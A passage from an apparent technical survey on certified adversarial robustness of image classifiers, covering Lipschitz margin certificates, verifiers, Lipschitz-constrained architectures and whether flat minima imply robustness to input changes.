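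A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, whereas a Lipschitz bound gives a lower bound. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that raises the loss and moves it back whenever it leaves the permitted ball. If PGD finds an adversarial example at distance 0.5, the nearest one is at most 0.5 away. If PGD finds none, one may still exist in the ball.

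### The margin certificate

Let y be the predicted class and M the logit margin, the gap between the logit of y and the highest other logit. If the logits have Lipschitz constant at most L in the Euclidean norm, an input change δ moves the vector of logits by some Δz of length at most L‖δ‖. The gap between y and a rival class j then changes by Δz_y − Δz_j. For a fixed length of Δz, this difference is largest when two entries are equal and opposite and the rest are zero. Each of the two then has size ‖Δz‖/√2, so the gap shrinks by at most √2‖Δz‖. The prediction therefore can't change as long as

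‖δ‖ < M / (√2 L).

The right-hand side is the certified radius, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) derived in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. In the maximum norm, 2 replaces √2, because one logit can fall by L‖δ‖ while another rises by the same amount.

The table gives the certified radius for a margin of 1. The last column expresses this radius as a change to a single pixel value, assuming pixel values range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255.

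| L | Certified radius | Steps of brightness in one pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.071 | 18 |
| 10³ | 0.00071 | 0.18 |
| 10⁴³ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

At L = 10³ the certified radius is already smaller than the smallest change an image file can record. At L = 10⁴³, adding the radius to a pixel value of 0.5 in single precision leaves the value unchanged.

Once L is known, computing the certificate requires only the logits from a single forward pass. Other guarantees require more computation. Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network's prediction is constant on a ball is NP-complete. Randomised smoothing, also common, classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, and its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

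Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that classifies a cat as a dog with high confidence may have a large certified radius around that input. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least some ε. The true robust accuracy at ε is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

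### What a vacuous bound leaves open

A certified radius can be tiny because the network is sensitive or because L is far above the true Lipschitz constant, and the radius alone isn't enough to determine which. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the product bound with PGD and with their own verifier on five networks trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constants. Their verifier bounds the logits on a ball around each input and splits the problem into cases where necessary.

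| Network | Estimated Lipschitz constant | Radius | Correct under attack | Proved by the verifier | Proved by the product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1,132 | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% | 0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 514 | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 325 | 0.031 | 75.5% | 61.5% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, first network | 632 | 0.125 | 63.5% | 49% | 0% |
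| CIFAR-10, adversarial training, second network | 446 | 0.125 | 53% | 42% | 0% |

Adversarial training means training on inputs that an attack has altered. For the second network in the table, a constant of 514 would certify a radius of 0.25 only at inputs with a margin above 182. The product bound certified none of the inputs, although the network is provably robust at 96.5% of them. A bound can therefore be uninformative even when it is far smaller than 10⁴³.

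A large Jacobian norm at a data point is much stronger evidence of sensitivity than a large Lipschitz upper bound, which may be loose. If the norm is 1,000, there is a direction in which the logits change at a rate of 1,000 per unit of input. The logits are then sensitive near that point, but the prediction may not be. For example, a classifier with one input x and the logits 1000x and 1000x − 1 has a Jacobian norm of about 1,414 everywhere, but the first logit is always larger by 1, so no adversarial example exists.

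An attacker needs the gap between two logits to change steeply with the input. If the logit for y exceeds the next-highest logit by a margin M, and the gradient of that gap has length g, a step of about M/g closes the gap, provided the slope persists that far. A margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1,000 suggest an adversarial example about 0.001 away, and taking the step will confirm whether it exists.

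Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version of the certificate that uses the gaps directly. If the last layer has weight vectors w_y and w_j for the two classes, and the layers before it have Lipschitz constant at most L′, then L′‖w_y − w_j‖ can replace √2L for that pair. In the example above, both weights are 1,000, so their difference is zero and the certificate correctly rules out any change in the prediction, whereas the original version gives a radius of 0.0005.

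A small gradient, by contrast, is no evidence of safety, because the network may be much steeper nearby. Defensive distillation, which Tsuzuku and colleagues mention, hid the gradients from attackers, but Carlini and Wagner later broke it.

### Why a small constant is not enough

Dividing the logits by L turns any L-Lipschitz classifier into a 1-Lipschitz one, as Béthune and colleagues observed and Newhouse and colleagues repeat. Suppose a network has a margin of 5 at some input and a Lipschitz constant of 1,000. Dividing all logits by 1,000 lowers the margin to 0.005 and the constant to 1, but leaves every prediction and the certified radius of 0.0035 unchanged. The certified radius depends only on the ratio of margin to constant, so we can infer little about robustness from a Lipschitz bound without the margins.

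Tsuzuku and colleagues trained a 16-layer residual network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, in four ways. The first used ordinary weight decay. The second used Parseval networks, which keep the weight matrices close to orthogonal, and the third used spectral norm regularisation, which penalises their largest singular values. The fourth, Lipschitz-margin training, is designed to increase the ratio of the correct logit's lead to the network's Lipschitz bound L. It computes L at each training step and adds √2cL to every logit except the correct one before computing the loss. The loss is then low only if the correct logit exceeds every other logit by more than √2cL, which means the certified radius is above c.

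| Size of attack | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularisation | Parseval network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.4% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 86.9% | 72.4% | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| 0.5 | 55.1% | 21.0% | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| 1.0 | 17.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.9% |

Methods that limit the weight matrices made almost no difference under attack. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because these methods don't enlarge the margins and because batch normalisation can undo the limit by scaling the signal back up. The attack ran for 100 steps from a single starting point, so a stronger attack would probably lower all the figures.

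The certificates guaranteed far less robustness than the same network showed under attack. With Lipschitz-margin training, the median certified radius was just above 0.029, but 86.9% of predictions survived attacks of size 0.2.

### Why local constants certify more

A change smaller than r stays inside the ball of radius r around the input, so a Lipschitz bound L_r for that ball is enough. The certified radius is then the smaller of r and M/(√2 L_r). The cap at r is necessary because the bound may not hold outside the ball.

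Reducing r can lower the local Lipschitz bound, but it also lowers the cap on the certified radius, which cannot exceed r. Suppose M = 1 and the local bounds are 20 for r = 1/2, 10 for r = 1/8 and 6 for r = 1/32. The largest ball gives a certified radius of 0.035 and the middle one 0.071. The smallest would give 0.118, but the cap reduces this to 0.031, so the middle ball is the best of the three.

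Xu and Sivaranjani computed local Lipschitz bounds for an MNIST network on balls with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The resulting certified radii were on average 6.14 times those from the network's global product bound of 236.4. Part of this gain comes from using local bounds, and part comes from their method being a tighter estimator than the product bound.

Tsuzuku and colleagues tried to separate such effects in a small MNIST network with ordinary training. Their upper bound on the global Lipschitz constant was 39.9 times their estimate of that constant, and the estimate was only 1.13 times the local constant. The adversarial changes they found were still 1.82 times as large as the radius that the local constant would have certified. The product of these three factors is 82, close to the ratio of the median adversarial change, 0.97, to the median certified radius, 0.012.

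In this network, almost all the slack came from the estimator, and using a local constant instead of a global one would have tightened the bound only slightly. The 39.9 may be somewhat too high, because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants by the largest gradients they could find. The last factor, 1.82, remains even with a perfect estimator, because the steepest slope within a ball need not lie on the way to the decision boundary and the attack may not have found the nearest adversarial example.

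### Do lower estimates go with greater robustness?

Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both were about 45% accurate without an attack. On 2,000 test images, the accuracy of the network with the lower bound fell more slowly as the attacks made larger changes to the images.

The bounds use root-mean-square norms. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, they correspond to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. For a margin of 1, the certified radii would be 0.82 and 0.0016, but the two networks probably don't have equal margins. The network with the lower bound gave the correct class a lower average probability before any attack, which suggests that its margins are smaller. A bound 500 times lower therefore doesn't imply certified radii 500 times larger.

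The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the Lipschitz bound. The network with the lower bound was trained with Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each weight update, and with a cap on the singular values of its weights. The other was trained with AdamW and weight decay. Each of these differences could affect robustness in ways that the bound doesn't capture.

Xu and Sivaranjani used tighter, local estimates. They trained two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one normally and one with a penalty on the size of its input-output Jacobian. Both reached at least 98% test accuracy. For eight radii from 1/256 to 1/2, they measured how often PGD fooled each network and computed certified local bounds at 20 sampled points. At every radius, the network trained with the Jacobian penalty had a lower average bound and was fooled less often.

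This result agrees with the theory, but the test is fairly easy because the penalty acts directly on the quantity that the local bound measures, and the comparison covers only two networks. A harder test would take many networks trained in different ways and check whether the ratio of margin to local bound predicts which ones withstand attacks.

### Training networks so that the bound is tight

The looseness of the product bound depends on training as well as architecture. When Tsuzuku and colleagues applied Lipschitz-margin training to their MNIST network, the estimator's error fell from a factor of 39.9 to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which exceeds the median size of the changes that fooled the ordinary network, 0.97.

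Other methods build the limit into the layers. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm gives a product bound of 1, but the layers may then shrink most directions, so the true constant can be far below 1 and the margins tiny. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because all its singular values are 1 and it preserves the length of every vector. One way to keep a matrix orthogonal during training is the Cayley transform,

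W = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A),

where A is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A. For a 2 × 2 matrix A with off-diagonal entries −t and t, W is a rotation by 2 arctan t. Training can change t freely, and W always stays orthogonal. ReLUs would still erase part of the signal, so these networks often use activations that preserve length, such as sorting pairs of entries or taking absolute values.

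A third family uses the slope restriction behind LipSDP. Kuang and colleagues describe SDP-based Lipschitz layers, which compute

h − 2W T⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix large enough that T − WᵀW has no negative eigenvalues. The Jacobian is I − 2W T⁻¹DWᵀ, where D holds the ReLU slopes of 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of W T⁻¹DWᵀ lie between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. With a single neuron, W = T = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes h − 2 ReLU(h) = −|h|, whose constant is exactly 1. The usual rule for residual connections would give 1 + 2 = 3.

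Kuang and colleagues ask whether such constructions are necessary. They add the plain product bound to the loss with a weight μ, which they raise when the bound is above its target and lower when it is below. They also replace the ReLU with a pair of activations, cos x and sin x. The squares of their slopes, −sin x and cos x, sum to 1, so the activation step preserves the size of a small change. The product bound ignores biases, but the hidden layers don't need them because cosine and sine together can represent any shift of a sine wave.

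They compared this method with four others, including SDP-based layers, on MNIST at ten target bounds from 10 to 100. This method had the lowest training loss at seven of the ten bounds. At a bound of 100, Sandwich layers, which build the LipSDP condition into the weights, had 2.5 times the loss of this method. At the three tightest bounds, a simpler method related to the SDP-based layers did better. The new activation helped most at intermediate bounds. A ReLU network trained with the same penalty had six times the loss of this method at a bound of 10, twelve times at 27.8 and less than twice at 100.

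The product bound can therefore compete with much more elaborate methods if the training objective favors a tight bound. This is probably because a large network can represent nearly the same function with many different weights, and the penalty favors weights whose layers don't stretch and shrink the signal unnecessarily. The advantage in training loss did not carry over to test accuracy, which was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Kuang and colleagues report no certified accuracies, so the experiment doesn't show which method gives the best guarantees.

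### Certified accuracy and what it costs

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents the largest Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers, with one to two billion weights. Most earlier ones had at most 32 million weights, underfitted even CIFAR-100, and gained little from greater size, whereas LipNeXt's results were still improving with size. It set new records for Lipschitz-based certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and on ImageNet it beat earlier Lipschitz-based models by up to 8% at a radius of 1. In an image with 150,528 pixel values, a change of length 1 can turn one value from black to white or shift every value by about two-thirds of a brightness step.

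Two changes made training at this size practical. First, at every training step, LipNeXt multiplies each orthogonal matrix by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity, which keeps it orthogonal without a compute-intensive transform. A short series approximates this second matrix, and a correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. Second, the network replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels by one pixel. Hu and colleagues prove that, for a single channel with wrap-around edges, a convolution preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

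Chiu and colleagues found that limiting the Lipschitz constant of small networks lowered their accuracy. They compared networks with identical layers, trained with and without the limit. On MNIST, the limited network had an estimated constant of 1.14 and an accuracy of 87.5%, compared with 98.5% for the two unlimited ones. On CIFAR-10, a network with a constant of 0.99 had an accuracy of 62%, and one with a constant of 325 had an accuracy of 80.5%. The verifier proved 54% of the limited CIFAR-10 network's predictions correct and stable at a radius of 0.094.

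The loss of accuracy varied widely in other experiments. On SVHN, Lipschitz-margin training lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. A modified version raised the median certified radius from 0.029 to 0.08 but was only 86% accurate. In Newhouse and colleagues' language models, a Lipschitz bound of 10 nearly halved accuracy.

### Is the cost inherent?

Part of the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness is unavoidable. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D, because otherwise some image between them would have to belong to both classes. A classifier trained to reach a radius above D/2 on both images must therefore fail on at least one. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if the required radius is very large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly stable but ignores its input. In their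 view, the choice of radius moves the network between this extreme and an accurate but very steep function.

However, this argument is about robustness, not the Lipschitz constraint itself. Dividing a Lipschitz classifier's logits by a suitable constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its accuracy. With two classes, the score of any classifier, Lipschitz or not, can be replaced by the signed distance to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This new score is 1-Lipschitz and gives the same predictions. As Brau and colleagues explain, its certificate is also exact, because the score's absolute value is the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A Lipschitz constraint therefore need not reduce accuracy any more than the desired robustness itself does, though it is difficult to find such a function by training.

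The MNIST networks of Chiu and colleagues support this second view. The adversarially trained network was provably correct and stable on 96.5% of inputs at a radius of 0.25. The limited network with the same layers classified only 87.5% of inputs correctly even without any perturbation, so it could not match this at any radius. Robustness at a radius of 0.25 therefore did not require most of the accuracy that the limited network lost. The limited network was faster to certify, however. The product bound took 0.1 seconds per image to certify 77.5% of inputs at a radius of 0.3, whereas the full verifier took about 7 seconds per image on the adversarially trained network.

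Network size may explain another part of the loss of accuracy. Kuang and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck and Sellke that fitting data with a low Lipschitz constant requires many more weights than fitting the data alone. LipNeXt keeps improving as it grows, which is consistent with this result. On MNIST, where classes are far apart, the evidence is fairly clear that better training can remove most of the loss at small radii. How much would remain on ImageNet with larger networks and better training is unknown, because nobody knows the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach there at a given radius.

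## Whether flatness in the weights implies robustness to input changes

Any small change to one input has the same effect on a network's output as some change to its weights. The first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁, so moving the input by δ changes the product W₁x by W₁δ. Adding W₁δxᵀ/‖x‖² to W₁ while keeping x fixed changes the product by the same amount. The Frobenius norm of the added matrix is at most ‖W₁‖₂‖δ‖/‖x‖, so a small input change corresponds to a small weight change, unless ‖W₁‖₂ is large or ‖x‖ is tiny.

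A network at a flat minimum, where small weight changes barely raise the loss, may still be sensitive to small changes in its inputs. The top Hessian eigenvalue, λmax, measures how a single weight change affects the average loss over all training examples. An attacker can choose a different change for each input, and an attack succeeds if that one input is misclassified.

### From weight gradients to input gradients

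Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, turn this idea into an inequality. Let f be a network with one output, and let u be the gradient of f with respect to the product W₁x. By the chain rule,

∇_{W₁} f = u xᵀ and ∇ₓf = W₁ᵀu.

The first gradient has length ‖u‖‖x‖, and the second has length at most ‖W₁‖₂‖u‖. Eliminating ‖u‖ gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖₂ / ‖x‖) ‖∇_{W₁} f‖.

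The next step links weight gradients to curvature. Suppose the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², averaged over n training examples, and the network fits every example exactly. The Hessian then equals its Gauss–Newton part, the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is the gradient of f(xᵢ) with respect to all the weights. Its trace T is the average of ‖gᵢ‖². The first layer's gradient is part of gᵢ and can't be longer than gᵢ, so

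average of ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖₂² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) T.

Ma and Ying state this result for the trace, T. The top eigenvalue gives a much weaker limit, because it guarantees only that T ≤ nλmax. With n = 50,000 training images and λmax = 20, the weight gradient can have length 1,000 at every image if these gradients are orthogonal to each other. A trace of 20 would limit their root-mean-square length to 4.5.

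The earlier network f(x) = b·ReLU(ax) illustrates the inequality. When it fits a single training example exactly, the trace of the Hessian equals λmax, which is (a² + b²)x².

| Weights (a, b) | Training input x | λmax | Bound on the slope | Actual slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (1000, 0.001) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| (0.001, 1000) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1 |
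| (10, 10) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 141 | 100 |

The first three rows describe the same function. The second and third have the same λmax, but the bound is a million times too large in one and almost exact in the other, because ‖W₁‖₂ differs. The last row has a λmax 100 times lower than the first and a slope 100 times higher. The training input is so small that changing a or b barely affects the output there, however steep the function is.

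If the first layer has biases, small inputs affect the bound less. The gradient with respect to these biases is u, whatever the length of x, so ‖x‖² + 1 can replace ‖x‖² in the bound. Adding a trainable bias, set to zero, to the network in the last row leaves the function unchanged but raises λmax from 0.02 to 100.02.

### What the derivation assumes

The Hessian equals its Gauss–Newton part only when the network fits the training data exactly. In *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) prove that the remaining part is small when the training loss is small. They also extend the inequality to networks with several outputs by using Frobenius norms of the gradients.

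The choice of squared loss matters more. Under cross-entropy, the factor p(1 − p) can make the curvature of a confident network vanish even if its weight gradients are large. MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet18 with cross-entropy and no weight decay. Its training loss and λmax both ended close to zero, but its Jacobian norm was relatively large. With weight decay, λmax was higher and the Jacobian norm was lower, so the flatter network was more sensitive to input changes.

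Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the curvature of a squared loss even for networks trained with cross-entropy. This curvature describes how the network's output depends on its weights, but it isn't the λmax that limits the learning rate during training.

The derivation also assumes that every entry of W₁ is a separate weight. Ma and Ying list convolutional networks and transformers among the models their argument covers, but these apply the same weights at many positions. A shared weight's gradient is the sum of the gradients from all those positions, which can cancel. For example, suppose a network with one trainable weight w computes wx₁ − wx₂ and has a single training example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and target 0. Changing w has no effect on the output there, so the curvature is zero, but the input gradient is (w, −w), which can have any length. For networks with shared weights,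 the inequality alone therefore doesn't establish a link between flatness and robustness, and the link needs to be tested by experiment.

Finally, the inequality limits the gradient only at the training points. Ma and Ying extend it to nearby inputs by assuming that the weight gradients don't grow too much when the weights move a little. MacDonald and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the Lipschitz constant over the data distribution is at most the maximum, over the training points, of the Jacobian norm at a point plus the amount the Jacobian varies in a ball around that point. Such an extension therefore depends on this variation, and they know of no work that measures it. Their theorem also covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce, which may not include an attacker's altered image.

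### How closely the two gradients agree in practice

Ma and Ying trained a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, with various learning rates and batch sizes. For each trained network they computed the root-mean-square length of the gradients with respect to the weights and with respect to the inputs. These two lengths were strongly correlated, even in VGG-11, where weight sharing removes the guarantee. Large learning rates and small batches tended to reduce both.

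Chen and colleagues point out that the inequality doesn't explain this correlation by itself, because the factor ‖W₁‖₂/min ‖xᵢ‖ can vary more than the curvature does. One nearly blank image is enough to make the factor very large. They replace 1/min ‖xᵢ‖ with the root mean square of 1/‖xᵢ‖, which gives a bound on the average Jacobian norm. If 999 images have length 10 and one has length 0.1, this makes the factor about 30 times smaller.

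The norm of the first layer remains in their bound. Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of dataset and architecture, varying the learning rate, batch size and starting weights. In some combinations, the Jacobian norm rose with the trace of the Hessian but tended to be lower in networks with a higher bound, because the factor multiplying the trace in the bound reversed the relationship.

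A version of the bound that includes every layer was more reliable. The same derivation works for any linear layer, with the layer's own input in place of x. Chen and colleagues sum the output's sensitivity to each layer's input and bound this sum using all the weight matrices. The sum and its bound were positively correlated in every combination they tested.

They also compared 181 pretrained vision transformers. Networks with lower adaptive sharpness, which measures the effect of relative weight changes, generally had a lower Jacobian norm after adjustment for the size of the input. Two model families, MobileViT and FastViT, didn't fit the trend. Without the adjustments for scale there was no correlation, so an ordinary trace or λmax would have been useless for comparing these models' sensitivity to input changes.

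In *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023) varied the width of convolutional networks and ResNets trained on images with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. The average Jacobian norm rose with width until the networks were just large enough to fit all the training data, then fell. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue followed the same pattern. The product bound also peaked near that width, which suggests the pattern isn't limited to the training points.

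Gamba and colleagues derive a related bound for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Near a minimum of the squared loss, the average squared length of this gradient is at most about

(‖W₁‖₂² / min ‖xᵢ‖²) × 2ℓ_max T,

where ℓ_max is the largest loss on any training example. At an exact fit ℓ_max is zero, so the loss has no slope at any training input. This is true of every exact fit, however steep the network, because the squared loss is at its minimum there. A bound on the slope of the loss can therefore look reassuring when a bound on the slope of the output would not.

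Low input sensitivity doesn't require a flat minimum either. MacDonald and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that label smoothing, data augmentation and mixup (training on blends of two images) all lowered the Jacobian norm, at least at moderate strengths, without lowering λmax.

### A robustness certificate based on the last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, apply the same idea to the last layer instead of the first. They split a classifier into a feature extractor φ, which contains all layers but the last, and a final weight matrix w that turns the features into logits. Suppose φ has Lipschitz constant L and the features φ(x) have length at least r. An input change of size δ then moves the features by at most Lδ, which is at most a fraction Lδ/r of their length. Changing w by the same relative amount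 can have the same effect on the logits.

Their measure of curvature is a version of relative flatness, which they call relative sharpness because low values mean a flat loss. For cross-entropy and a single example it is

κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ(x)‖² Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. Expanding the loss in powers of the relative change gives a gradient term, a curvature term and a remainder. At a minimum, Walter and colleagues drop the gradient term and conclude that the loss rises by at most

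δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

for k classes and m features. Solving for δ gives a radius within which the loss should rise by no more than a chosen tolerance. They don't intend this bound to be tight in practice. It depends on L, so flatness in the last layer can't make up for a feature extractor that is very sensitive to its input. In a deep network, the known upper bounds on L may also be far too large.

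### A counterexample with three training examples

The certificate has a more basic flaw. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, points out that at a minimum of the training loss only the average gradient is zero. The gradients of single examples can all be nonzero and still cancel, but the certificate is supposed to hold for each example separately.

Opazo's counterexample is a classifier with one input x and two classes, whose logits are 0 and x ln 2. All three training examples have x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0, so no classifier can fit all three. This classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, which minimizes the average loss. The derivatives of the three losses with respect to the second weight are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which sum to zero.

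Moving the input of a class 1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss from ln(1 + 2⁻¹) to ln(1 + 2⁻⁰·⁹⁹), an increase of about 0.0023. With L = 1 and r = 0.99, the certificate of Walter and colleagues allows an increase of only 0.000011, less than 1/210 of the actual increase. The gradient term they dropped is (ln 2)/3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0023, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

Opazo's repaired bound keeps this term. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes. For every change d to the features,

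increase in loss ≤ ‖g‖‖d‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖².

The second term follows from the fact that a quantity with range R has a variance of at most R²/4. The curvature of the loss along any unit direction in feature space is the variance of the class weights along that direction, with the predicted probabilities as weights, so it never exceeds D²/4. For a loss tolerance ε, the certified radius in feature space is

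2ε / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²ε/2)).

Dividing it by L gives a radius for the input. The table compares the two bounds on the three-point example.

| | Loss increase at x = 0.99 | Radius for a tolerance of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual value | 0.0023158 | 0.00043 |
| Walter and colleagues | 0.0000110 | 0.030 |
| Opazo's repair | 0.0023165 | 0.00043 |

The counterexample refutes a guarantee about the loss, but the predicted class stays the same for all positive x, including x = 0.99. The flaw doesn't depend on contradictory labels, because with cross-entropy and finite weights, the gradient of a single example is exactly zero only if its features are zero.

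Opazo also tested whether the missing term matters in trained networks, using five ResNets and 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images. Opazo moved the features in the direction of the loss gradient by a chosen fraction of their length. Up to a fraction of 0.003, the loss always rose by more than the curvature term allowed. At 0.001, the gradient term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term. The repaired bound held in every case but loosened as the changes grew, from typically 4% too high at a fraction of 0.00001 to 38 times too high at 0.01. These tests did not cover changes to the images themselves.

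A second problem with relative sharpness is that κ can become arbitrarily large without any change in the predictions. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class adds the same number to all the logits, which doesn't affect the softmax output, but it can increase ‖w‖² and therefore κ without limit. In the three-point example, adding 10 to both weights makes κ about 446 times larger. The original certificate then allows an increase of 0.0049, which happens to be enough to cover the true increase. Opazo removes this ambiguity by subtracting the average weight vector from every class before computing κ. The repaired bound doesn't need this correction, because it depends only on differences between classes. However, it doesn't contain κ, so it is no longer a certificate based on flatness.

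A weaker connection still holds for examples that the network classifies correctly. If the wrong classes have a total probability q of at most ½, the sum in κ is at least 2q(1 − q), which is at least q. The length of g is at most qD. For given weights and features, a very small κ therefore implies a small q and a small gradient, so the loss rises slowly at first. But the bound on this rise is proportional to δ, whereas the bound in the original certificate is proportional to δ². For a misclassified example, q can be close to 1 while κ is close to zero.

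### Flat regions where the network is wrong

The main experimental finding of Walter and colleagues concerns this last case and doesn't rely on the faulty certificate. κ is computed without the correct label, so a confident prediction gives a low κ whether or not it is right.

Walter and colleagues tracked the sharpness measure κ during PGD attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. κ rose as the image approached the decision boundary, peaked there, and fell almost to zero on the other side, while the loss kept rising. The attack had moved the image into a flat region where the network gave a wrong class high probability. They found the same pattern with other architectures, with CIFAR-100 and in several earlier layers of a wide ResNet. In attacks on three language models, κ also rose and then fell for some prompts.

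The drop in κ can help detect an attack. A simple threshold on κ distinguished altered images from unaltered ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knew about the threshold might avoid detection by stopping closer to the boundary, where the network is less confident.

In a second experiment, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor s, which changes the curvature and makes the network more confident without moving the decision boundary. At large s, the loss stayed almost constant as an attack moved away from the original image, then rose suddenly. Images with a lower κ tended to have a wider flat region around them, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100.

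Such a network can look robust when it isn't if it is tested only with direct attacks. At s = 1, PGD with changes of up to 8/255 reduced accuracy to 0%. At s = 100, the same attack left accuracy unchanged at 93%. But the adversarial images found at s = 1 fooled every scaled version of the network.

The attack failed because the loss gradient vanished. With two classes and a logit margin M before scaling, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−sM)), and its slope in M has magnitude s/(1 + e^(sM)). For M = 5, this is 0.0067 at s = 1 and about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁶ at s = 100, which rounds to zero in single precision. Scaling the logits does not change the certified radius based on the margin.

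Walter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a ResNet-18 with adversarial training. Its flat regions in input space were about 20 times wider than those of the ordinary network, but the trace of its last-layer Hessian was similar, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6, so one could not have detected the large gain in robustness from the trace alone. They attribute the similar curvature to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

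### Flatness of the adversarial loss

A stronger correlation appears when flatness is measured on altered images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, compared many variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, mostly with ResNet-18. Their robust loss is the cross-entropy on images that PGD has altered by up to 8/255 per pixel value. They measured its flatness in two ways, both on 1,000 test images:

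- Average-case flatness is the average rise in robust loss when random noise changes the weights of each layer by up to half of that layer's norm.
- Worst-case flatness is the rise when an optimiser chooses the weight changes and the image changes together to raise the loss. The limit on the weight changes is 0.075% of each layer's norm.

In both cases a lower number means a flatter loss. The adversarial images have to be recomputed for every change to the weights, since images that fool the original network may not be the worst ones for the changed network.

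Across all the networks, robust loss had a correlation of 0.85 with average-case flatness and 0.54 with worst-case flatness. Worst-case flatness was also less repeatable, changing from 6.49 to 5.1 when the basic network was retrained. When Stutz and colleagues measured average-case flatness on unaltered images, its correlation with robust loss fell to 0.27.

Both flatness measures differ from λmax. λmax describes infinitesimal weight changes in the worst direction, while average-case flatness uses large changes in random directions. Both measures also scale the weight changes to the weights in each layer, so rescaling a layer doesn't affect them. Stutz and colleagues show how much rescaling affects λmax by scaling the convolutional layers of one network, whose batch normalisation cancels the change. Halving these weights raised λmax from 1,990 to 7,936, and doubling them lowered it to 505.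 All three versions misclassified the same 62.8% of test images, either without an attack or under one.

The table shows some of their results. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after changes made by AutoAttack, a strong collection of attacks. The flatness measures and λmax are from the end of training.

| Training method | Robust error at the end | Robust error with early stopping | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | λmax |
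|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.8% | 54.6% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 1,990 |
| + weight averaging | 60.0% | 53.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | – |
| + Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 56.9% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 5,773 |
| + self-supervision | 57.1% | 56.8% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 389 |
| + adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 53.6% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 1,200 |
| + extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | – |

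Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between λmax and robustness across methods. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that looks for flat regions, ended with nearly three times the λmax of ordinary adversarial training but a lower robust error. Within a single training run, however, λmax rose as the network began to overfit and its robustness on new images declined. λmax may therefore be more useful for tracking one network during training than for comparing networks.

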